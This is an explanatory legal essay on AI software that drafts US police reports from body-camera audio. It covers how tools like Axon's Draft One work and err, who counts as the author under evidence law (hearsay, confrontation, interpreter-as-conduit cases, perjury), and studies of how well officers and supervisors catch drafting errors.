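# Who is the author when AI drafts sworn evidence in criminal cases

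## How AI drafts a police report and how courts use it

A police report is an officer's written account of who was present at an incident, what they did and said, and why the officer acted. It is usually the only written record of the incident. Since about 2024, some US police departments have given officers software that drafts the report from body-camera audio or dictation. The officer reads the draft, changes what seems wrong, signs it and files it.

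AI-drafted police reports cause problems for criminal courts because American evidence law treats a statement according to who made it and gives the accused ways to question that person. It was easy to tell who made a statement when officers typed their own reports. But if a language model writes a sentence and an officer signs it, the officer can testify and still be unable to explain where the sentence came from.

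The *drafting tool* is the AI software that drafts the police report. The *AI draft* is the text the tool produces before the officer changes anything, and the *final report* is the text the officer signs or swears to and files. The *record of edits*, if the department has one, is the stored data showing what the tool wrote, what the officer changed, and when.

### From recording to signature

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, from Axon, which makes the Taser. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the camera's audio uploads automatically when the officer stops recording, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording ends.

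That transcript can be messy. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (ASR is automatic speech recognition), Axon engineers Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe vehicle noise, radio chatter and people talking at once, and warn that the software may assign one speaker's words to another. At a roadside stop, this could turn a passenger's "I've had a few" into the driver's. Accents and African-American vernacular also make transcription less reliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The memo also describes a Utah case in which a film was playing in the background of a recording, and the draft reportedly said the officer had turned into a frog. An officer would notice that error before signing, but dialogue from a television crime drama would be harder to spot.

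Draft One works only in English, so Axon advises officers to translate out loud. In noisy places, it also advises them to repeat back what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. This is sensible for getting a clean transcript, but it means the report may contain only the officer's version of what a witness said.

Before the draft appears, the officer picks the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. Kulkarni and colleagues write that they kept the incident type and charge out of text generation so that the model would not write conclusions about the suspect. In Axon's own records software, however, the draft includes whatever the officer has already entered in the form's other fields. The officer can also type or speak extra details on another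 screen, and the model works them into the narrative. Draft One does not store those notes, though its audit log shows whether the officer gave any. A sentence with no source in the audio may therefore have come from an officer's note that no longer exists.

The transcript and notes then go to a large language model, along with standing instructions that Axon wrote. Such a model has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to go together, and it uses those patterns to generate new text. The COPS Office (2025), the US Justice Department's community-policing office, reported that Draft One ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT and that its rival, Truleo's Field Notes, ran on Amazon's Bedrock service.

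The model has to turn fragments of conversation into a narrative, and it can add facts as it does so. If an officer shouts "drop the gun", the draft might report the shout, or it might report that the suspect was armed, an example from Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a Carnegie Mellon University project in which the input recorded only that an assault victim did not go to a medical facility, but the report said the victim refused to go. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a more serious error from Australia, where an officer was testing Draft One on a past case. The draft said a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, although on the footage she had said there were no threats.

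By default the model writes in the first person. The "I" is in the text before the officer has read a word of it.

When the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, the model can leave a bracketed blank marked INSERT, and Draft One blocks submission until the officer deals with every blank. This doesn't catch gaps that the model has filled with a guess, because those sentences look finished.

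Departments can turn on other checks. One inserts absurd sentences in the draft for the officer to remove, such as Axon's example about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Another requires the officer to change a share of the words, from 10 to 40 per cent. Moving words, deleting them and filling in blanks all count, so an officer could reach the threshold without checking any facts against the recording. The officer can compare the draft with the transcript beside it, but may not be able to watch the video. When an administrator creates a new category of user, the default setting lets those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch the footage. The first experiments on how often officers catch errors are not reassuring.

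To finish, the officer types their name under an acknowledgement. Its default wording affirms that the officer has reviewed the report in detail, believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection", and will testify to its accuracy if needed, even though the text began as an audio recording. *Generative Suspicion*, a Criminal Legal News summary of work by the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, explains that departments can reword the acknowledgement and that it need not appear in the final report that reaches court. Draft One keeps the AI draft only if the department has switched that setting on, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report the software wrote.

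Then a supervisor reviews the report. In Boulder, Colorado, the police chief told the COPS Office that a first-line supervisor looks over each report and that the department compares reports with footage every month. The comparison with footage matters most, because a supervisor who was not at the scene and reads only the text can catch an omission or an absurd detail but cannot detect an invented detail that sounds ordinary.

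### What the microphone misses, and what it adds

Draft One can use only the spoken words in a recording. In a drink-driving case, this leaves out much of the evidence, such as the smell of alcohol, red eyes, a hand fumbling for a licence, or a driver pointing to answer a question. Even slurred speech may appear in the transcript as ordinary words.

Axon's remedy is for officers to say aloud what they are observing and deciding. The recording then proves that the officer said "I smell alcohol" at the time, but whether there was a smell still depends on the officer's word. Boulder's chief reasonably pointed out that if an officer says someone appears drunk, the video will support or undercut the remark, which is true of visible signs such as a stagger. Some newer tools also use the images. Carahsoft's *Code Four Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's page, advertises a product that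 drafts from camera footage as well as transcripts. That should help with gestures but not smells, and it introduces a new kind of mistake, since turning video into accurate text is harder than transcribing speech.

Drafts also include speech that the microphone picked up but the officer never noticed or has forgotten. The COPS Office reported that users count this as an advantage. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes a draft in Oklahoma City that contained a remark the officer did not remember hearing. Including such remarks may well make the account more complete, but the officer who signs it cannot vouch for them from memory, whatever the acknowledgement says.

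### How many departments use the tools

There seems to be no national count of police departments using AI to draft reports. The most recent figure is from Fradella and White, who in December 2026 put the number of US departments using Draft One in the hundreds. Kulkarni and colleagues counted 326 agencies piloting the system in early 2025. The country has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so even several hundred would be a few per cent.

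Vendors' figures are higher but measure other things. Truleo's entry on Police1, a trade site, claims over 1,100 agencies for a platform that does much besides reports. Code Four claims more than 100 in Carahsoft's *Law Enforcement AI Platform for Police Reports & Digital Evidence*. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* says more than 500 agencies had gone live on Axon Assistant, a voice assistant in the camera. Officers also produce reports with it, but it is a separate product from Draft One. These figures shouldn't be added together because one department can buy several products.

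Surveys of general AI use are even less help. In PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), 22.8 per cent of 1,975 respondents, who included firefighters and corrections staff, had used AI to support operations. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of agencies at a 13-agency roundtable were deploying at least one AI tool of any kind. No whole number of agencies out of 13 comes to 83 per cent, so the figure is probably a share of attendees. Local reporting may be more useful. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a "small but growing number" of departments in that state.

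Departments also differ in which cases they allow Draft One to be used for. By default, it is disabled for felonies and arrests, but each department can change that setting. San Francisco was piloting it for citations and lower-level cases, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). In early 2025, Oklahoma City used it only for minor incidents that did not lead to arrests, after prosecutors advised caution. Boulder had started the same way but by then used it for everything, including a sexual assault case.

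Some officers draft reports with AI tools other than these products, so vendors' customer lists don't capture all AI use. In a 2025 opinion, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that body-camera video showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to compile a use-of-force narrative from a brief description, as Fortune (2025) reported. She thought the practice might explain inaccuracies in the agents' reports. A participant at the National Policing Institute roundtable warned that officers were using AI whether or not anyone had approved it.

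The tools are also spreading to sworn documents, such as the affidavits (written statements made under oath) that officers use to ask a judge for a warrant. C3 AI (2025), a software company, describes a product that it built for a criminal investigative agency using more than 1,000 past warrants from investigations of internet crimes against children. An investigator uploads the case documents, and the software drafts each section of the search warrant. There is less evidence that Draft One is used this way. EFF suspects that it is, since its template for public-records requests lists warrant affidavits among the documents to ask for. Draft One also lets an officer copy the finished narrative and paste it into any document, including an affidavit. The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* already offers judges guidance on applications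 that contain AI-generated information.

### What the report does in a criminal case

A prosecutor reads the report to decide whether to file charges and which ones. If the police arrested someone without a warrant, a judge has to find *probable cause*, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest, a search warrant or continued detention. The judge often relies on a sworn statement that repeats the report. Warrant applications also use material from it. The defence and the prosecution refer to the report when they negotiate a plea. Before a trial, the officer rereads it, perhaps a year or more after the event, and the defence lawyer checks it for conflicts with the testimony.

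Nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, and Fradella and White conclude that the police report is often the main account on which a case is resolved. Most of evidence law's protections against a bad report apply at trial, which few cases reach.

The rule against hearsay is the most familiar of those protections. *Hearsay* is a statement made outside the present hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. Say a neighbour tells an officer that a red car hit the fence, and the prosecutor wants to use the officer's report to prove that a red car did. The neighbour is the *declarant*, the person who made the statement. She is not in court, so nobody can ask how well she sees or whether she has a grudge against the car's owner. Courts exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies. If the prosecutor offers her words only to explain why the officer went looking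 for a red car, they are not hearsay. The report is a second out-of-court statement, the officer's account of what the neighbour said, and the court needs a separate ground for admitting each one.

*Cross-examination* is the questioning of a witness, under oath, by the side that did not call them. The *Confrontation Clause* of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives an accused person the right to confront the witnesses against them, in practice mostly by cross-examining them. It covers *testimonial statements*, which are made mainly to establish facts for a prosecution. An officer's write-up of an arrest for the prosecutor is usually testimonial, while a call for help during a burglary usually is not. Hearsay law is a separate test, and a statement can pass it but still fail under the Confrontation Clause. Both rest on the assumption that a person made the statement and could in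 principle be called to testify.

### An invented report

The following case is invented, and it will serve as the example from here on. One night an officer stops a car that has drifted over the centre line, and arrests the driver for drink-driving. His department has changed the default settings so that Draft One works for arrests. He skips the screen for extra details and has entered nothing about the driver's condition anywhere else, so for these facts the tool has only the audio. His final report contains these sentences:

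1. "I smelled alcohol on the driver's breath."
2. "The passenger stated that the driver had drunk four beers at dinner."
3. "The driver swayed as he stood beside the car."
4. "The driver's eyes were bloodshot and watery."

The officer said the first sentence aloud at the car window, and the model put it into report language. The second comes from a remark the microphone picked up while he was talking on his radio; he does not remember it. The third has no source in the audio, where nobody mentions the driver's balance. The model added it, perhaps because accounts of drink-driving stops often include such a line. The driver may still have swayed, and the officer left the sentence in because he thought it sounded right. He typed the fourth himself after the AI draft appeared. He then signed the report, which does not show where each sentence came from, and his supervisor approved it.

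The officer signed all four sentences and declared himself willing to testify to them, which makes him the obvious candidate for author. Vendors favour this answer. Code Four's sales text has the officer "own" the final submission, which serves the company's interests. But the drafting tool, which cannot be put under oath, chose the words of three of the four sentences and also supplied the fact in the third sentence.

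The model's maker is a less obvious candidate for author. Axon's staff wrote the model's instructions on what a good report contains. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) points out that neither the police nor anyone else in the system can see the vendors' methods. Stanley (2026), writing for the ACLU, the civil-liberties organisation, argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company that sells police other equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment, and could train its model accordingly. He describes an incentive and does not claim to have found a company doing this. In the invented case, it would matter if, for example, the driver complained about a Taser.

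The passenger on the recording is the only source for the detail about the four beers, but she never saw or signed the report.

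## Deciding whose statement each sentence is

The law usually treats all four sentences as the officer's because he signed them, no matter who drafted them. Lawyers use the term *adoption* for making another person's words one's own by signing, swearing to or approving them. In a case about a defendant who had signed a written statement, the Ninth Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated its earlier remark that "a signature would ordinarily make adoption plain".

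Under Rule 801(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, a statement is something a person says, writes or conveys by conduct such as a nod, and intends as an assertion. Only a person can be a declarant under Rule 801(b). Software is not a person, so the sentence about the driver swaying was nobody's statement before the officer signed, and if it is anyone's statement now, it is his.

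This identifies the declarant but does not make the report admissible. Hearsay law lets a prosecutor use a defendant's own signed statement against him, which is why the courts in these cases cared about adoption. The officer is only a witness, so his report is still hearsay if the prosecutor offers it to prove that the driver swayed. The passenger is still the declarant of what she said about the beers, even though the officer signed the report.

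Courts sometimes consider more than the signature when deciding whether someone adopted a statement. In *U.S. v. Orellana-Blanco* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant had not adopted a record of his interview even though he had signed it. There was a considerable language barrier, the interpreter had missed large parts of the interview, and there was evidence that the written answers were not word for word. The officer in the invented case reads English and was at the scene, so he could hardly use this decision to disown his report, even though an AI draft is not word for word either.

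### Affidavits that lawyers draft

Lawyers routinely write affidavits for witnesses to sign, and the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Resolution Trust Corporation v. Bright* (1993) shows how much they may add to what a witness has told them. A government corporation was suing two men over their conduct at a Dallas savings association. Its lawyers interviewed a former senior employee, Barbara Erhart, and drafted an affidavit that included things she had never told them. One of the lawyers warned her about the additions and told her to read the draft very carefully. She corrected it. The lawyers then pressed her to say that the two men had been more directly involved in a disputed calculation, and showed her other evidence of their involvement. She refused because she had no personal knowledge of it, and signed only after two more rounds of changes.

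The trial judge thought the lawyers had tried to manufacture evidence and barred them from practising before him. The Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that a lawyer does not automatically act in bad faith by adding statements to a draft that the witness has not yet discussed. It also held that trying to persuade a witness, even aggressively, is different from asking her to swear to something the lawyer knows is false. These lawyers had made sure that Erhart would sign only if she agreed with the contents.

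*Bright* was a dispute about punishing lawyers, so it did not decide what counts as adoption. It does support the view that a statement can be the signer's even when someone else chose the words and even proposed some of the facts. But Erhart had information that the officer lacked. The lawyers told her that the draft contained new material, while nothing marked the sentence about swaying as an addition. They also offered a source for each disputed line, either their interview notes or other evidence such as a bank memorandum. And she knew they represented one side of the case, whereas an officer may take an AI draft for a neutral summary of the recording.

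### Interpreters as conduits

The closest human parallel to a drafting tool is an interpreter, who puts one person's words into different words that a police officer may later repeat in court. American courts disagree about whose statement the English version is when the officer did not understand the original language and the interpreter does not testify.

Most courts treat the interpreter as a *language conduit* who merely passes on what the speaker said, so the English words count as the speaker's own. Xu (2014), in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence*, describes an influential early example, *United States v. Da Silva* (1983). The appeals court treated a Spanish interpreter as the defendant's agent because the interpreter had no motive to mislead and there was no reason to think the translation was inaccurate.

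The leading case is *United States v. Nazemian* (1991). An undercover drug agent held a series of meetings with the defendant in Paris. As the Ninth Circuit later recounted in *United States v. Garcia*, the interpreter was a friend of the agent's informant and never testified. The agent told the jury what he had heard in English. The court allowed this and set out four questions for later cases:

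- Which side supplied the interpreter?
- Did the interpreter have a motive to mislead or distort?
- How qualified and skilled was the interpreter?
- Did later actions fit the translation?

If the answers are good enough, the words are the defendant's, and she cannot complain that she had no chance to cross-examine herself.

The Minnesota Supreme Court went further in *State of Minnesota v. Lopez-Ramos* (2019). Police had used a Spanish interpreter on a commercial telephone line to question a man about the sexual abuse of a 12-year-old girl. Spanish was his second language, after Mam, a Mayan language. The state could identify the interpreter only by first name and identification number. The court held that the Confrontation Clause did not apply to the interpreter, because an interpreter converts language without adding content, much as a court reporter turns speech into text. It reasoned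 that a machine or someone with a dictionary could do the job, and that nobody would call the machine a witness. If the defence doubts a translation, it should object that the prosecution has not laid a proper foundation, meaning that it has not shown the translation to be sound.

Three justices dissented. Justice Natalie Hudson wrote that the majority had confused what interpreters aim to do with what they actually do. At trial, the court interpreter first translated one of the defendant's answers as saying he was drunk, then corrected it to say he was afraid. Hudson also imagined a trusted go-between carrying messages in English between an officer and a suspect in separate rooms. The prosecution would clearly have to call that person to testify, and she could not see why this should change when the go-between also has to translate.

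### Interpreters as witnesses

In *United States v. Charles* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that the interpreter is a declarant too. Manoucheka Charles arrived at Miami airport from Haiti with a travel document that carried false details. The only dispute was whether she knew they were false. An officer who spoke no Creole questioned her through a telephone interpreter. He told the jury she had said that she noticed on the plane that the document was "illegal" because it didn't fit her profile. There was no other evidence of her knowledge. Her lawyer could not ask the interpreter which Creole word had been translated as "illegal", or whether it could have meant something else.

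The court found that Charles had made one set of statements in Creole and the interpreter had made another in English. The officer had heard only the English ones. The court reasoned that the two sets were not the same because interpreters translate concepts rather than individual words. Questioning the officer was no substitute for questioning the interpreter, because he could only repeat what the interpreter had told him. Charles still lost her appeal because her lawyer had not raised the objection at trial and no earlier decision had made the error plain.

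Ross, in a comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, gives the example of a defendant who seems to admit that his car was "loaded". Without the interpreter, nobody can tell whether he meant loaded with drugs or with ordinary goods. Bolitho, a law professor at Campbell University, argues that the conduit theory rests on a false premise about what interpreting involves, and that calling the interpreter the speaker's agent contradicts agency law.

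*Charles* is the minority view. In *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023), a federal court in the Virgin Islands reviewed the split, noted that the Supreme Court had not settled it, and sided with *Nazemian*. The Ninth Circuit was still applying its own rule in 2024, although one of its judges, Marsha Berzon, wrote in *United States v. Romo-Chavez* (2012) that the rule is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's newer confrontation decisions.

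### Which view fits a drafting tool

In its remark about machines, which a prosecutor could quote, the Minnesota court was imagining a device that converts each word into another language. Draft One builds a narrative from pieces of a conversation, and *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) discusses how such tools fill both factual and legal gaps. The reason for not calling the interpreter, that interpreters add no content, does not apply wherever the tool has added some.

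The answer therefore has to differ from sentence to sentence. The tool did act as a conduit for the statement about the smell of alcohol. The officer said it aloud, the model reworded it, and he can testify about both what he smelled and what he meant. The sentence about bloodshot eyes can be attributed to him without any theory about conduits, because he typed it himself.

The conduit view also seems to fit the passenger's remark about the four beers, but it helps the prosecution less here than it did in *Nazemian*. In the interpreter cases, the original speaker was the defendant. Here it is the passenger, so even if the words are treated as hers, the court must still decide whether the defence must have a chance to question her. That depends on whether her remark was testimonial. It probably was if she was answering a police officer, but probably not if she was muttering to the driver while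 the officer used his radio. "The passenger stated" makes either one sound like an answer to the police. The model may also have changed the substance. If she said "he had about four", someone has to ask where "beers" came from. The defence can check her words against the recording, if it still exists.

The sentence about the driver swaying fits neither view. Nobody said it, so the tool had no statement to pass on as a conduit. *Charles* describes the problem better, because the content came from an intermediary and the witness in court can't explain it. But the remedy in *Charles* was to bring in the interpreter for questioning, and nobody can question the tool. A court that followed the reasoning in *Charles* would probably have to exclude the sentence unless the officer could say that he saw the driver sway.

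If a court applied the *Nazemian* questions to a drafting tool, the prosecution would face some difficulty. The police supplied the tool. In *Romo-Chavez*, the Ninth Circuit gave that factor only slight weight, but said it would count for more if a government interpreter also asked his own questions. Choosing what goes into a report seems closer to asking questions than to plain translation. The software has no motive of its own, although its vendor has commercial interests.

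Skill would be harder to show. In *Saldana-Sanchez*, the District Court of the Virgin Islands was not satisfied with a description of the interpreting company as large and multinational, because the government had offered nothing on the interpreter's qualifications. In *United States v. Lucas-Hernandez* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the test applies even when the witness did his own translating. The witness, a border agent, had taken a two-month Spanish course and admitted that he could not hold a conversation in Spanish. The court thought checking competence was "even more critical" when nobody had tested or certified the translator. By the same reasoning, prosecutors should have to show how often a drafting tool makes mistakes and in what kinds of content, since a tool that reports dialogue well may still invent physical descriptions.

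The last question, about later events, is the easiest to adapt. Courts look for outside support for a translation, and body-camera footage of the driver standing beside his car would directly support or contradict the sentence about his swaying.

### Personal knowledge and the oath

Officers sign many reports without swearing to them. When the law requires an oath, as it does for warrant affidavits, the signer does not always need a notary. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1746, the signer can generally replace an affidavit with a signed and dated declaration, made under penalty of perjury, that the contents are true and correct. Many states have similar laws. The federal statute's requirements do not depend on who wrote the text.

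Rule 602 is more relevant to the problem. It allows a witness to testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has *personal knowledge* of it, which roughly means having seen, heard or otherwise perceived it. The officer has personal knowledge of the smell and the bloodshot eyes, if he noticed them, but not of what the driver drank at dinner. He could normally testify that he heard the passenger talk about it, subject to the hearsay rule, but he doesn't remember hearing her. If he has replayed the recording, he has learned only what is on it.

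As things stand, he has no personal knowledge of the swaying either. Rule 602 is weak here because his own testimony is enough to satisfy it. If he tells the court "I saw him sway", the judge will normally let the jury decide whether to believe him. He may even be sincere. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, warns that a summary of the recording can reshape an officer's memory. An officer who reads several times that a driver swayed may come to picture it.

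An affidavit for a warrant can include what other people told the officer, so he need not have witnessed everything in it. But an officer who swears that "the passenger stated" something is swearing that she said it. He needs some basis for that, and a line in an AI draft is a poor basis if he hasn't checked the recording.

### Signing a false sentence without noticing

Suppose the officer copies his report into a sworn affidavit, but the driver had stood still. Federal perjury law covers anyone who willfully signs as true a material statement they do not believe. If the officer remembers the driver standing still and leaves the sentence in, he has probably committed perjury. But in the invented case, he thought the sentence sounded right. If he believed it, he was careless but did not commit perjury.

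An officer who never noticed the sentence had no belief about it. A prosecutor could argue that he therefore didn't believe what he swore to, but it would still be very hard to prove that he willfully swore to a falsehood. He would be at more risk if he had avoided reading the draft so as not to find mistakes, since courts often treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

Some states have stricter wording. Under California's penal code, an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true is equivalent to a knowing lie. This could apply to an officer who realises he has no memory of any swaying and swears to it anyway, but probably not to one who sincerely believes the sentence.

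The officer's clearest falsehood may be his acknowledgement that the report matches his recollection, since he presumably knows that he does not remember the passenger's remark. If the department made him sign the acknowledgement under penalty of perjury, a prosecutor would have to prove only that he knew he did not remember the remark, not what he believed about the driver's balance. The department would also have to change the wording, because an honest officer could not sign it for any report that contains speech he had missed.

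All of this weakens the oath as a deterrent. An officer who makes up a sentence knows it is false, so the threat of perjury applies as he writes. An AI draft can contain a false sentence without anyone having decided to lie. The threat then works only if the officer notices the error, and an officer who skims may be safer from a perjury charge than one who reads closely and has doubts. Perjury charges against police seem to be rare, and departments can punish carelessness without proving a lie. But the oath is supposed to make people careful before they sign, and here it gives them little reason to look for errors they don't already suspect.

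It also gives a dishonest officer an excuse. If he invented the bloodshot eyes, he could say the software wrote the sentence and he failed to catch it. Only the AI draft or a record of edits would show otherwise. Stanley warns that background audio an officer never heard could supply a justification for an arrest after the fact. The passenger's remark about the beers could do this. The officer cannot say that it influenced him, but anyone reading the report would take it as one of his reasons for the arrest.

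The Minnesota Supreme Court explained that an interpreter's oath is meant to impress on the interpreter a legal duty to interpret fairly and accurately. (As Hudson pointed out, the telephone interpreter in that case had not taken an oath.) The drafting tool can't owe such a duty, so the officer's oath has to cover both his own honesty and the tool's accuracy, and he may know very little about how accurate the tool is.

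### Formal or informed adoption

When a court says that an officer adopted a sentence, it could mean only that the officer signed it (*formal adoption*), or also that the officer could have said it from memory when signing (*informed adoption*). All four sentences meet the formal test, but only those about the smell and the bloodshot eyes also meet the informed one.

The best argument for formal adoption is that it always leaves someone responsible. If officers could disown whatever the software wrote, the defence could no longer confront an officer with the sentence about swaying as his own false statement, because he would say it wasn't his. A signature is also easy to verify, while nobody can reconstruct what an officer remembered about each line on the night he signed. Much of the law already works this way. California's statute on AI-drafted reports treats the official report, but not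 the AI draft, as the officer's statement. The federal Jencks Act, which governs the disclosure of witness statements, covers statements that a witness has signed, adopted or approved.

Another argument is fairness. Courts hold defendants to statements they signed through an interpreter. In *United States v. Lili Tydingco*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the use of such a statement against a woman who had returned to the police station to review it and could not identify a specific translation error. It would be odd to hold a trained officer, reading his own language, to a lower standard.

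Informed adoption seems to serve the purpose of questioning better. Courts identify a declarant so that someone can test what that person saw and remembers. If the officer can only say "it was in the draft and it sounded right", the defence usefully learns that the sentence is worthless, but still doesn't know whether the driver swayed. The defence gets even that answer only if the officer is frank and the case reaches a hearing.

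Decisions about translation give this standard some support. After *Charles*, the Eleventh Circuit allowed prosecutors to use translated transcripts of recorded calls without calling the original translator. An agent who had listened to the calls and reviewed the transcripts and a man who had been on the calls both testified that the transcripts were substantially accurate, and both faced cross-examination. They could vouch for the translation because they had checked it or knew what they had said, knowledge that a signature alone would not have given them.

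Memory is a demanding test, though, because officers have always reported things they learned from dispatchers, colleagues and documents, and in a good report they name the source. The Constitution doesn't seem to require that a witness remember, either. In *Romo-Chavez*, the interpreter testified but may not have remembered the interview, and the Ninth Circuit said that the chance to cross-examine him about his faulty recollection would have been enough. And if reading a draft can plant a memory, an officer may sincerely remember something the model invented and so pass the test.

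The two standards suit different purposes. A signature should be enough to make the officer answerable for every sentence, including the ones he missed, but not to make a sentence evidence that something happened. Before accepting a sentence as evidence, a court should want to know that the officer perceived the event, or that he checked the sentence against something and said what it was. Rule 602 already sets a similar requirement for live testimony, and Rule 803(5), which covers a witness's old records, requires that the witness "made or adopted" the record while the matter was fresh.

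This would still let officers include details they had failed to notice at the scene. The officer could replay the recording and write two sentences that he could swear to: "On the body-camera audio, a woman's voice says the driver had about four at dinner. I do not remember hearing this at the time."

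## Testing whether officers' review catches the errors

Adoption assumes that the person who signed the report also checked it. Normally, both the officer and a supervisor have a chance to check the report. The officer was at the scene and can compare the AI draft with memory, the transcript and, if the department allows it, the footage. The supervisor often has only the finished text. Researchers have tested supervisors' reading directly, but the evidence on what officers do before they sign is less direct. It comes mostly from how long officers take and from errors that somebody happened to notice.

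### Supervisors reading finished reports

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2026), in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, recruited 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial, an average of 4.4 per report, without knowing which reports involved AI. According to the ACLU's account of the study, officers had drafted 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One.

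The raters found no reliable difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, estimates that the accuracy gap would move a report from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th. That is about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but not trivial effect.

The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038. If supervisors saw no difference in accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred. But the supervisors rated six qualities, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly good evidence. Six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false alarm. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. Unless the researchers singled out accuracy in advance, the result is only suggestive.

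The researchers also point out that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six qualities, which would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time if the six scores were independent. The scores probably aren't independent, since a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, a few bad ones could also account for much of the gap.

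The supervisors were also probably judging accuracy from the text alone, since neither the paper's abstract nor the ACLU's account mentions the researchers giving them footage or transcripts to compare with the reports. A supervisor reading that way would have no reason to doubt the sentence about the driver swaying in the invented drink-driving case. That sentence might even improve the report's score, because a report on a drink-driving stop looks more complete with a line about balance.

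The approval decisions matter more for a court than the ratings do. Supervisors approved only about 22 per cent of the reports in each group, which matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt. They apparently did not base their rejections on whatever made the AI-assisted reports seem less accurate. They also rated those reports less complete, as one would expect when the tool works only from a transcript, but still approved them at the same rate.

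The ACLU concludes, more hopefully, that experienced police managers are not fooled by AI's polish. The ratings give that some support, but a supervisor's doubts about a report protect no one if the supervisor approves it anyway. But the equal approval rates are imprecise. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 90 concerned AI-assisted reports, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

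Supervisors did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. Software measures showed that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read on average, but the supervisors' ratings did not reflect these differences. A department therefore can't count on supervisors to read AI-assisted reports more carefully unless someone tells them which reports those are.

### How long officers take

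Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier randomised trial, reported in *No Man's Hand*, in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Matthew Barter is a police lieutenant. They assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and compared 755 reports. They measured only the time between opening a report and submitting it.

They found no significant saving. The main estimate was 30 minutes less per report, but some reports stayed open for so long that the plausible range ran from a saving of 107 minutes to an increase of 48. The result is clearer without the longest 5 per cent of reports, where officers with the tool took about three minutes longer on the rest, give or take seven. That rules out anything like the 82 per cent saving in Axon's publicity, which came from one department's testimonial. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a year also found no effect.

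This could be good news about review, because officers may have used the time they saved on drafting to check the AI draft. Barter told Proof News, in *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, that this was probably part of the explanation. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), which quotes a Forbes investigation, describes Manchester officers removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts that the tool had missed. EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and that the deputy chief said reviewing drafts had cut into the time savings.

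But the Manchester result may have more ordinary explanations. Officers also had to enter details of every person and piece of property, which Draft One did not do for them, and many already used templates for common incidents. The timestamps can't show how much each explanation accounts for the result. They show even less about whether an officer who spent ten minutes on a draft compared it with anything or only improved the wording.

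The Manchester officers also had reason to be careful. The trial began with a 17-minute training video that repeatedly stressed the need to verify the draft, and everyone knew that researchers were studying them. The 2026 study probably took its 80 reports from this trial. If so, newly trained officers had already reviewed the reports that received the lower accuracy scores.

Adams said on RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time. Barter's explanation is that there is "a lot less thinking to do", which feels like saving time. This is worrying because checking a report is mostly thinking. Officers who misjudge how long a report took may also misjudge how carefully they read it, so their assurances that they read it carefully deserve some caution.

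Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports. That is 22 minutes a report, almost exactly the 21.93 minutes that users estimated in the study by Axon's own engineers, Kulkarni and colleagues. If the company's total is also based on users' estimates, it has the same weakness that was found in Manchester.

The argument about time matters in court because careful review uses up the time that departments are paying to save. Before the trial, a report in Manchester took about 55 minutes on average. An 82 per cent cut would leave about ten minutes for the whole report, including data entry. An officer could read the draft in that time but could not replay a twenty-minute stop. A lawyer who learns that a department has saved a very large amount of time has reason to ask which checks its officers stopped making.

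### Errors that people caught

The best-documented errors are ones that somebody caught, and in most cases that person had something to compare the text with.

According to Fradella and White, the officer in the Australian test, which ABC News reported in October 2026, caught the false threat by reviewing the body-camera footage. The test used a past case, so the error never entered a live case file. The test was also easier than ordinary work in one respect, because an officer testing a tool is already looking for mistakes. On a normal shift, the same officer would have had other calls waiting and less reason to replay the recording.

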